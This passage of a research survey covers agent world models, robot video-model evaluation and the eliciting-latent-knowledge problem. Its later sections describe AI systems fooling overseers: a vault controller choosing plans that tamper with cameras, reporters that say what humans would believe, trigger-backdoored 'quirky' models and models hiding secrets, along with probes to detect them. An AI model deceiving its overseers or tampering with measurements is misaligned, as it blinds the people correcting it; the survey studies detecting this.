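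In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a larger model from Alibaba, with 35 billion parameters, to predict the next observation in environments such as computer terminals and web searches. They then used it as an agent without further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also improved on six other benchmarks, including some with kinds of tasks that weren't in the prediction training.

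The team compared what happened in Terminal-Bench tasks with what the model had explicitly predicted, in its reasoning, that the environment would do. Accuracy was 69.9% before the training and 78.3% after it. The model made these predictions while deciding what to do, rather than in answer to a separate question.

The score leaves out every turn in which the model didn't state a prediction, so it could rise because the model had become more selective about when to predict. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 70 are correct. If it stopped making 11 of the wrong ones, its accuracy would rise to 70/89, or 79%, without any of its predictions improving. The two versions of the model also took different actions and so faced different situations. To rule out these explanations, a tester could stop both versions at the same points and require a prediction each time.

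The Qwen Team interprets the results as direct evidence that the agent succeeds more often because it predicts better. But these experiments had no control with mismatched or random targets, so accuracy and success could both have risen for some other reason.

### Giving agents a simulator

If poor predictions were the main obstacle, an agent should improve when it can look up the correct ones. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can read images simulate an action before taking it. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were correct. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and included GPT-5 and Llama 4. The tasks were Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building and moving objects with a robot arm.

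On average across the tasks, six of the nine models did worse with the simulator than without it, one did the same, and two improved slightly. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48%. Maverick used the simulator at least once in nearly every task, but GPT-5 did so in only 21%. When the researchers made the models simulate their actions first, average performance fell further.

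The agents often got stuck in loops, kept revising their plans without making progress, or misread the simulated result. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to use simulation to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options. Tasks with more simulator calls had lower success rates, although this may partly be because agents called the simulator more on harder tasks.

Part of the loss may come from the experiment's rules. In the published procedure, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real one does, so the more an agent simulates, the fewer real actions it has left. The models are also no longer current, and newer ones may use a simulator better. But the study shows that an agent can have access to a correct prediction and still make a bad choice.

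Like the maze model that Saleh trained only to be useful, a simulator can help an agent even when its predictions are false. The Qwen Team used a world model to imitate a search engine in worlds with invented facts and web pages. A 35-billion-parameter agent trained only in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 out of 100 on a benchmark of real web searches. The invented facts were useless outside training, but the agent had learned how to refine a search and when to open a full page.

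### Testing learned rules before using them

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that uses the comparison between prediction and result while the agent is working. The agent keeps a list of rules about its environment, each with the evidence for and against it. This list is separate from the language model, which doesn't change.

Wang's group illustrates the method with an agent that has to make a chemical, compound X. The agent expects X to be stable up to 120 °C, but when it heats X to 100 °C, the compound breaks down. The method then works as follows:

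1. The mismatch prompts one or more hypotheses, each stating that a certain action under certain conditions will have a certain observable result. X may have broken down because of the temperature, the length of heating or the container.
2. The agent tests these hypotheses with later observations or an experiment. Before an experiment, it fixes what result would support the hypothesis and what result would count against it. If the required conditions didn't occur or the result is ambiguous, the test counts as neither.
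3. A hypothesis becomes a validated rule only after enough support from separate episodes, objects and tests. The surprise that prompted it isn't enough.
4. Only validated rules may change the agent's predictions or plans. If later evidence contradicts a rule, the agent narrows it to the cases where it still holds, suspends it or drops it.

Setting the test in advance prevents the agent from explaining away a failed prediction, as Claude 4 Sonnet seemed to do in AutumnBench when it kept looking for a pattern in random movement. Requiring independent evidence also makes the agent less likely to treat one accident as a general rule.

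Wang and colleagues compared EvoBelief with a version that had the same basic components but couldn't use any learned rules. In both versions, the part of the agent that proposes actions had no memory of past transitions.

| Language model and game | Without learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ALFWorld | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4, ALFWorld | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ScienceWorld | 46.7% | 64.4% |
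| GPT-5.4, ScienceWorld | 53.3% | 71.1% |

EvoBelief also did better by 11 to 22 points when both versions had such a memory. In a simulated reactor laboratory, where the agent had to discover numerical laws by experiment, EvoBelief completed 83% of the normal tasks and 58% of the harder ones, while the other methods completed none.

Both versions use the same unchanged language model, so these results are better evidence that correct predictions help than a simple before-and-after comparison would be. But the comparison tests the whole system, including how it combines rules into plans. Another control could swap the predicted results between rules, like Che's mismatched targets. If the agent did nearly as well with the swapped rules, the rules' content couldn't explain much of the gain.

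### Whether the stated prediction guides the action

Che's group measured predictions with one prompt and task success with another. For the prediction prompt, the model had to describe the result of an action that the agent had already taken. For the task prompt, it had to reason about its situation and choose an action, but didn't have to predict the result. A model trained on mismatched outcomes might therefore have learned to answer the prediction prompt wrongly while still acting on sound expectations. In that case, its low accuracy score wouldn't show that its world model had got worse.

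A prediction in the reasoning just before an action is closer to the decision, but it may not guide the decision either. In one of Che's examples, the model trained on mismatched outcomes is at an open microwave with an apple it has to heat. It writes that using the microwave won't work because there is no apple inside, and considers the stove instead. It then uses the microwave anyway, which heats the apple, contrary to its prediction, and it later completes the task.

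In an example from the Qwen Team, the agent's actions matched its predictions much more closely. The agent had to set up a mailing list with the mail server Postfix, which kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before prediction training, the model expected Postfix to choose a delivery route before checking whether the address existed, and it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After training, the model correctly predicted that Postfix would check the address first, and it added the address to the table of known recipients. The setup then passed all the tests.

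Single examples can't show how often either pattern occurs. A tester could collect cases in which the stated prediction was wrong and count how often the agent made the mistake that the prediction implied. Che's labelling instructions already help with this by separating actions that an agent rejected because of a predicted result from those it rejected because of something it had already seen, such as an empty drawer. The published rates of revised choices combine both.

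Changing the written prediction would provide stronger evidence. Suppose an agent writes that opening a fridge will reveal an egg, and then opens the fridge in 90 out of 100 runs. The tester edits the prediction to say that the fridge will be empty, and lets the model continue from there. If the agent now opens the fridge in only 20 runs, the prediction influences its choice. If it still opens the fridge in 88, the prediction probably has little effect. As a control, the tester should also make an unrelated edit of similar length, because any unexpected text might change the model's behavior, much as random weights sometimes changed the Sokoban agent's route.

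Even a large effect would show only that the model responds to the words, not that the original words reported what it expected. *Therefore I am. I Think* found that probes could often identify a model's decision before it began to write its reasoning. A tester could use probes to check whether the choice is identifiable before the model states its prediction. If it is, and editing the prediction doesn't change the action, the model probably made its decision first and added the prediction afterward.

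The tester can also use the method of Richens and colleagues to compare the probability that an agent states for an outcome with the probability implied by its choices between goals.

EvoBelief makes part of this connection easier to trace. The agent proposes actions before it consults the learned rules, and the system first predicts each action's outcome without them. Whenever a rule changes the agent's action, the system records the rule, the prediction or plan it changed, and what happened. A tester can then see which learned rules affected a decision. The record doesn't show why the language model proposed those actions, and the model may contain information about their likely results that its stated predictions leave out.

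## Robots that plan in learned video models: imagined and real outcomes

A robot that works from camera images can predict its next observations as a video. An *action-conditioned video model* takes the current image and a sequence of actions, such as a series of gripper positions, and generates the frames the camera should record if the robot carries out those actions.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, describe how an agent can plan with such a model. If a robot arm has to press a button, the steps are:

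1. The robot proposes several action sequences, such as different approaches to the button.
2. The video model generates a video of each sequence.
3. A scoring program, often a model that can read images, rates how close each video comes to the goal.
4. The robot carries out the sequence with the best score, or just the first part of it, then takes a new image and starts again.

Developers also use video models to compare policies without running every one on a real robot. The policy receives generated images instead of camera images, and the video model generates the results of the policy's actions.

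### Realistic videos of the wrong outcome

Suppose a gripper closes just beside a piece of fruit. A model trained mostly on videos of successful grasps may still generate a video in which the fruit rises with the gripper. Every frame can look real, although the actual fruit stays on the table. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated video with this mistake.

The simplest measure, *image similarity*, compares each generated frame with the real one and can easily miss such an error. If the fruit covers 1,600 pixels of a 640 × 480 image, drawing it in the gripper instead of on the table changes only about 1% of the image.

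*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a robot video model. On recorded actions, the versions had almost equal overall video-quality scores, at 72.8 and 72.5. Those scores did not reveal how much the versions differed on altered actions, where human annotators found interaction errors, such as an object rising after a missed grasp, in 48% of the first version's videos and 6% of the second's.

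A stricter test is whether the prediction changes when the action changes. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this sensitivity to interventions as a separate ability from generating a long video. A tester can keep the starting image and move the end of the gripper's path a few centimetres to one side, so that the gripper should miss the fruit. If the predicted video still shows the fruit rising, the model has failed to account for the changed path.

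*iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models on 4,900 tasks, using nine measures of visual quality, action following and memory. Some models take text commands and others take key presses or camera positions, so the benchmark translates 81 basic movements into each format. These movements shift or turn the viewpoint, so a model could follow all of them correctly and still wrongly predict what happens to a cup when a robot pushes it.

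The prediction should also show no change in things the action doesn't affect. *Dual Exam* gives world models fixed actions in 400 cases, then checks whether the requested changes appear and everything else stays the same. Among the models that completed all the cases, the highest score was 21.7 out of 100. Some models kept the right number of objects but altered other parts of the scene.

### Ranking five ways to press a button

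A video model can respond to every change of action and still rank the wrong action sequence first. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, tests for this by giving a world model a short history of observations and five action sequences. Four of the sequences are similar variations and one is random. The model predicts the total reward for each sequence, and the benchmark selects the one with the highest predicted total.

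Reka has already run all five sequences in the true environment, here a simulated robot arm. The best sequence reaches a button and presses it down, for a reward of 620. Three near misses reach the button but barely press it, and earn 272, 265 and 211. The random sequence earns 33.

The table shows three made-up models that put these sequences in different orders. Each sequence appears as its true reward.

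| Predicted order, best first | Rank correlation | Mean maximum rank violation | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620, 265, 272, 211, 33 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 272, 620, 265, 211, 33 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 620, 33, 211, 265, 272 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

*Rank correlation*, here Spearman's version, is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of sequences and d is the difference between a sequence's true and predicted rank. It is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. The first two models each swap one neighbouring pair, so both get 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. But the first model confuses two near misses that differ by 7 points, while the second puts a near miss ahead of the only sequence that works.

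The *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, accounts for the size of such mistakes. For each sequence, a tester finds the other sequences that the model ranks on the wrong side of it and records the largest difference in true reward, or 0 if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values. The rewards in the table are rescaled so that 33 becomes 0 and 620 becomes 1, which keeps the MMRV between 0 and 1. For the second model, the 348-point mistake becomes 348/587 = 0.59. It counts for both sequences in the swapped pair, so the MMRV is 2 × 0.59/5 = 0.24.

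Reka's main score, *normalised regret*, depends only on the sequence the model would choose. It is the reward lost by choosing that sequence instead of the best one, divided by the difference in reward between the best sequence and the random one. The second model loses 348 of a possible 587, for a regret of 0.59. The third model has a regret of 0 because it ranks the best sequence first, even though it ranks the other four in reverse order. Those errors wouldn't matter if the robot could carry out the best sequence, but if something blocked that path, the robot would choose the random one.

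Reka also measures how far the predicted rewards are from the true ones, because a model can choose the right sequence by luck. If a model predicted a full press for every sequence that reached the button, it would give the best sequence and the near misses the same score. Choosing at random among those four sequences would earn an average reward of 342, for a regret of 0.47.

### Acting on predictions in a closed loop

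A closed-loop test shows what happens when a robot keeps acting on its predictions, which a set of fixed sequences can't show. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that closed-loop tests are stricter because small errors can accumulate and disrupt control.

An earlier version of WorldModelGym had such a test. A fixed, trained policy saw only the world model's predicted images, while its actions took effect in the true environment. Reka divided the reward the policy earned this way by the reward it earned with real images. A policy that earned 500 with real images and 400 with predicted ones would have retained 80% of its performance. Reka used a fixed policy so that a planner's strengths and weaknesses wouldn't affect the score.

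World-in-World includes a planner and measures whether adding a video model helps an agent complete tasks. The four tasks, all in simulators, are recognising a partly hidden object, finding the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. The table shows results for agents whose actions came from a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. The extra training used recorded actions and observations from the same kind of simulator.

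| Task | Number of episodes or questions | No video model | Best video model without extra training | Best with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object | 551 | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Find a place | 144 | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions (score) | 184 | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Move objects | 200 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The models helped most when the agent needed to know what it would see from another position. For moving objects, the best result was only four more successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. A weaker policy improved much more on the same task, from 24.0% to 44.7%. Some of that gain may have come from a second program choosing between several plans. Swapping the generated videos between plans, much as Che and colleagues mismatched their training targets, would show how much the predictions contributed.

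Generating more videos also helped. When the average number of predictions per episode rose from 3 to 11, one model's success rate at recognising objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

### Comparing imagined and physical trials

Google DeepMind has used more than 1,600 real trials to check a video model's predictions about robot policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to predict images from a two-armed robot's four cameras. They tested eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag, using 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction. The trial total includes later tests in altered scenes.

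Each policy acted for eight seconds in the video model, and people judged whether it succeeded. The predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately and had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were lower than the real rates.

The researchers also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least and the unfamiliar objects most. Across these conditions, the MMRV was 0.06 and the Pearson correlation was 0.86. Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The model was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly with them.

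The generated videos could also reveal specific mistakes. In one, a policy told to close a laptop did so without first removing the scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated the scene with real props, the robot made the same mistake. However, the video model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

These correlations compare success rates, so they don't show whether the model was right about individual trials. For example, if a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 real trials and the model predicts success only in the other 25, the success rates match even though every prediction is wrong.

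A developer can check for this by matching each imagined trial with a real one. *ViTacWorld* (2026) started 600 imagined trials from the recorded starting points of real ones, with 50 for each combination of three policy versions and four tasks. Across the 12 combinations, the imagined and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a rank correlation of 0.79, and differed by an average of 12 percentage points. These figures still compare overall rates rather than the outcomes of matched trials. Part of the correlation may also come from some tasks being harder than others, and predicting that doesn't help a developer choose between policies for the same task.

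### Replaying a real robot's actions

Duan and colleagues tested the predictions more directly by giving video models the exact actions from real recordings. People controlled one of two kinds of robot or used their own hands in 275 episodes, and a policy controlled a robot in another 60. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. The human-operated episodes lasted about two minutes each and included many attempts, around 40% of which failed.

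Each model received the first image and the full sequence of actions. A vision-language model then checked the generated image of the end of each attempt against yes-or-no statements about the real result, such as whether the gripper was holding a cup. A separate score measured how closely the robot and objects in the generated video followed their real paths. The table shows both scores, out of 100, for the AgiBot G2 robot under human control.

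| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole episode | Motion, first 30 seconds | Motion, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

All five models got worse over longer episodes. They were much better at predicting the robot's motion than its effects on objects. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the arm's position but only 45 for the objects. One generated video followed the arm's movements closely but showed a drawer still open after the real robot had closed it.

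The model with the most accurate motion didn't always predict the most outcomes correctly. In full episodes with the other robot, YAM, GE-Sim scored 60 for motion and 49 for outcomes, while Cosmos 3 scored 35 for motion and 63 for outcomes. GE-Sim's larger lead on the AgiBot G2 may partly reflect its earlier training on a closely related robot.

The outcome scores depend on an imperfect judge. When people chose between pairs of videos, they agreed with the benchmark's measures 88% to 93% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 40 correct result images with images from the previous attempt, the outcome score fell by only 68% on average, so the judge must have accepted some wrong results. Each recording shows only one outcome, so a generated video of a weak grasp slipping may count as wrong even if such a grasp fails half the time.

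### Whether visual quality predicts success

In World-in-World, the visual quality of a model's videos did not reliably predict task success. Zhang and colleagues rated visual quality with programs trained to match human preferences, and models with high ratings often helped the agent less than others did. Success was more closely related to *controllability*, which the researchers measured by how similar the predicted view after an action looked to the true one.

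In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They joined 324,000 short video segments from a public competition into longer episodes and compared these with real robot trials. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings of the models as substitutes for real trials.

However, those ratings partly measured visual quality, so some correlation with it was inevitable. An episode got 3 points for the right outcome and good visuals, 2 for the right outcome and poor visuals, 1 for the wrong outcome and good visuals, and 0 for the wrong outcome and poor visuals. A minimum level of visual quality probably does matter, because a policy will struggle to act sensibly when the video becomes incoherent.

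Other visual measures were misleading even by this standard. Background consistency had a correlation of −0.45, because a still video has a perfectly stable background but shows no effect of any action.

### Too few trials and unrepresentative failures

Physical trials are slow, so some comparisons use very few, and even a perfect world model can then seem to rank policies wrongly. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used five real trials for each combination of task and policy. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, the worse policy will appear better about 17% of the time with five trials each, and the two will tie about 20% of the time. With 50 trials each, the worse policy will appear better only about 2% of the time.

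The source of the failures also matters. A person controlling a robot may miss a piece of fruit in a smooth, deliberate movement, while a policy may hesitate, shake or try to correct itself. In WorldOracle's human-controlled episodes, GE-Sim scored higher for outcomes than IRASim. In the policy-controlled episodes, IRASim scored 62 and GE-Sim 57, a difference within the margin of error. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the generated video.

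### Reducing imagined success

Robot recordings contain many more successes than failures, which may explain why video models often predict success after a mistake. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* made tasks look easier than they were. The Veo results show that a model can also underestimate success, so testers need to measure the bias for each model. Rankings of policies become less accurate when the model turns near misses into successes, as in the button example.

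One remedy is to train on more failures. About 20% of the attempts in WorldOracle's AgiBot training data failed or went badly, so models could learn what follows a missed grasp. Collecting such data takes time. For DreamTrue, Li and colleagues instead created new actions by changing the end point of recorded gripper movements. No real videos showed what these actions would do, so the researchers had people label visible errors in generated videos, trained a second model to recognise those errors, and used its scores to train the video model further.

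This further training reduced interaction errors from 48% of the 160 test videos to 6% (from 77 videos to 10). GE-Sim 2.0, which did not have this training, made errors in 12 videos. The annotators could judge only whether a video was physically plausible. If the model showed the gripper missing an object that it would really have picked up, the video might still look plausible and count as correct.

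Another remedy is to change how the model receives the actions. Ma and colleagues trained versions of the same video model with different kinds of action input. Without action input, the model scored 0.158 for following the real arm's path. Feeding in the actions through the network's attention layers raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the planned gripper positions as images and combining them with the video input raised it to 0.353. But the WorldOracle results show that a correct arm movement doesn't guarantee a correct outcome.

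*Physical Canvas* (2026) tested whether adding training on the state of the scene would bring a video model's imagined outcomes closer to real ones. It compared imagined and real success rates for three policies on four tasks, in batches of 20 scenes. With the added training, the average correlation between the two rates rose from 0.60 to 0.89. The gain was largest for handling test tubes and blocks, and minimal for a Rubik's cube task, where the original model was already close to the maximum.

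## The diamond in the vault: correct sensor predictions and a wrong outcome

Even a video model that predicts every frame correctly predicts only what a camera will record. People usually care about something else, such as whether the fruit is in the basket, and they infer it from the image. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to show how that inference can fail when an agent chooses actions based on the images it predicts they will produce.

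### A vault that only has to look safe

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many devices that can together stop a thief. People can watch the room through a camera, but the devices are too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system operates them. Its world model, the *predictor*, is an action-conditioned video model like those robots use for planning. People rate some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for the action sequence whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

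One sequence of actions might stop a robber at the door. Another might let the robber leave with the diamond while the camera continues to show it on its pedestal. If the predictor is accurate, both predicted videos match what the camera later records. People would rate the two sequences equally, because they can't follow the actions well enough to see that the diamond is stolen in the second.

The full state of the vault includes where the diamond is and whether the camera is working properly. Two states can produce the same image: the diamond is there and the camera works, or the diamond is gone and someone has tampered with the camera. A score that compares predicted images with recorded ones can't distinguish these states, no matter how long the rollout is. A closed-loop test can't either if the tester uses the same camera to decide whether the diamond is safe.

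The SmartVault's predictor predicts the images correctly, so this isn't model exploitation. The error is in what people infer from the images. A more accurate predictor wouldn't correct that error, and might make it easier to find plans that take advantage of it.

Extra cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently capable security system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and people would then have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from it.

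### Two reporters with the same training score

The predictor must account for tampering to predict what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training the reporter to answer according to what the predictor has computed.

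A reporter resembles the probes that Bush and colleagues trained on the Sokoban agent. The researchers could get the right answers by waiting for the game to end, but the vault's owners have reliable answers only for situations they understand. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on those situations and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

Christiano's group describes two reporters that this training might produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's encoding of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

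The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label people can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after clumsily covering the camera with a photograph | An obvious photograph of the diamond | No | No | No |
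| A robber takes it after tampering that nobody can detect | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes | No reliable label |

Both reporters get the first three cases right, so their training scores are equal. The fourth case would distinguish them, but people don't know the right answer. If someone labelled it from the video, the label would be "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for a correct answer.

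Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. It may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, but its developers don't measure sunshine, so they can't reward it for being right. They prove that no training method that uses only feedback on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept can do equally well.

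The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent. It also doesn't rule out methods that depend on how a network computes its answers.

### Better labels and earlier answers

Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies and look for a counterexample to each, a possible situation in which the remedy would still produce a bad reporter. One remedy is to get labels from people who know more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool someone watching the video, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera system has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator uses one, while the viewer happens to check three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates this viewer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

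The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more careful viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It gets every training case right, because each trick came from a human operator and a thorough enough human could recognise it. But it would miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands. The predictor might have learned that physics from its data, in which case the direct translator would report the tampering.

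*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, so that people can later ask for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want. The same counterexample could apply if the model learned only to imitate the best evaluator in its training.

Another remedy changes what training rewards rather than the labels. Suppose the predictor works through events in ten stages, establishing at stage 7 that the robber has left with the diamond and at stage 10 what the camera will show. The direct translator can answer after stage 7, but the human simulator needs the images from stage 10. Penalising the reporter for using later stages and for its own computation should therefore favour the direct translator.

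But suppose the robber tampers with the camera at stage 3 and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that stage, the predictor has established that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed. On cases that people can label correctly, this rule gives the right answer, sometimes sooner than the direct translator does. The penalty would then favour a reporter that hides the theft.

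The counterexamples vary in strength. For a simpler penalty on computation time, Christiano's group couldn't rule out that a well-chosen set of training cases would make the direct translator faster than any alternative.

### Language models that answer wrongly for "Bob"

Researchers can test these ideas if they know the true answers and keep them out of the training signal. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to make particular mistakes. They took eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each model on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, making 96 "quirky" models.

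The model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 21 + 34 = 65. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, it answers based on whether the city is in the eastern hemisphere.

The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts for the easiest quarter of the questions, then tested them on Bob's prompts for the hardest quarter. In the training data, the model's output nearly always matches the right answer, so a probe could learn to read either one. These two possibilities resemble the two reporters, with the model's own output in place of a viewer's belief.

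The researchers scored the probes by *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best type of probe averaged 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the researchers moved from Alice to Bob without also making the questions harder.

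Probes of the middle layers usually followed the right answer, but probes of later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well as at the best layer on the kind of question it was trained on. This rule can be applied without knowing the correct answers to Bob's questions.

They also tried *anomaly detection*, which flags unusual internal activity without working out the right answer. Their best detectors learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions and distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* discusses using this approach in the vault to notice when the camera shows a diamond for an abnormal reason.

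Correct answers were probably easier to extract from the quirky models than they would be from a vault predictor. Each quirky model had learned to output correct answers for Alice, which would favor encoding them in an accessible form. A vault predictor may never have had to state where the diamond is. The questions put to the quirky models were also about existing facts, not about what an action would cause.

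### Telling real successes from fake ones

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original thought experiment. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a simulated vault, and three measurements then check for signs of the diamond. A small language model with 350 million parameters predicts the measurements from each program, and the researchers use the model's internal activity to find out whether the diamond is really there.

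The training data has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* part, in which they can be wrong. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive and the diamond is safe. In another 10%, all three are positive but the diamond is gone. A planner that accepted every untrusted program with three positive predictions would therefore lose the diamond one time in five, even if it predicted every measurement correctly.

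The most successful method uses failed attempts at tampering. When one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all three measurements were positive. Without being given the diamond's true location in the untrusted programs, the probe distinguished real successes from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe, trained to tell untrusted positive cases from trusted ones, scored 0.91.

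To use such a score, a tester has to choose a cut-off. Roger's group estimated, without using the true labels, a cut-off that should let through 5% of the fake successes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Those rates don't show how many real successes the cut-off would reject.

The other three datasets were harder.

| Dataset | Measurements | Outcome of interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
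| Generated stories | What an auditor would find after three checks | Whether an AI system in the story earns its target profit | Probes beat simple baselines but stay far from the near-perfect score of a probe trained on true labels |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text has three features | Whether the original text met a certain condition | Some probes beat the baselines, but not by enough to match one trained on true labels |
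| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its listed tests | Whether the program is correct | No method clearly improves on the baselines |

The first two of these datasets use GPT-4's answers as the true outcomes, so some of the labels may be wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about the vault programs. According to one passage, no method came close to a probe trained on the true labels, but according to a summary table, four methods did.

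The successful method needs examples of failed tampering that resemble successful tampering inside the network. Roger and colleagues think a lack of such examples may explain the weaker results on text properties and function correctness. They also used fixed datasets, so no agent was trying to avoid detection. An agent trained to get good measurements would have an incentive to avoid inconsistent ones, which would deprive the probe of its training examples.

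### Tests since 2025

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that a wider range of detectors performed less consistently than the 0.95 average suggests. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but need improvement before anyone relies on them for more serious decisions.

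*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests something closer to the human simulator. In ordinary data, users expect an assistant's statements to be true, so a probe could be detecting either the truth or the user's expectation. The researchers separated the two by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which makes false statements the expected ones. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one type of truth worked on other types but did poorly on this data and on sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear.

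Part of the difficulty comes from how researchers train their probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. It notes that the probes differ mainly in their training data, and many described as detecting deception were actually trained on examples of lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports more encouraging results for detecting sabotage and unspoken deception. Some of its test models, like those trained to answer wrongly for Bob, give wrong answers only after a trigger, such as a formal greeting.

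Other studies hide a piece of information and test whether an investigator can recover it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a model gives hints about a secret word that it has learned not to say. The researchers could recover the word both from the model's responses and from its internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it. In every setting, the best methods supplied the beginning of a response and let the model continue it, without examining its internal activity.

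*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that are already censored instead of planting a secret in a model. This is more realistic, but people can still check what these models know, just as they can check a planted secret. So a good result on these models is weaker evidence about knowledge that no person has.

### Whether the worst case matters

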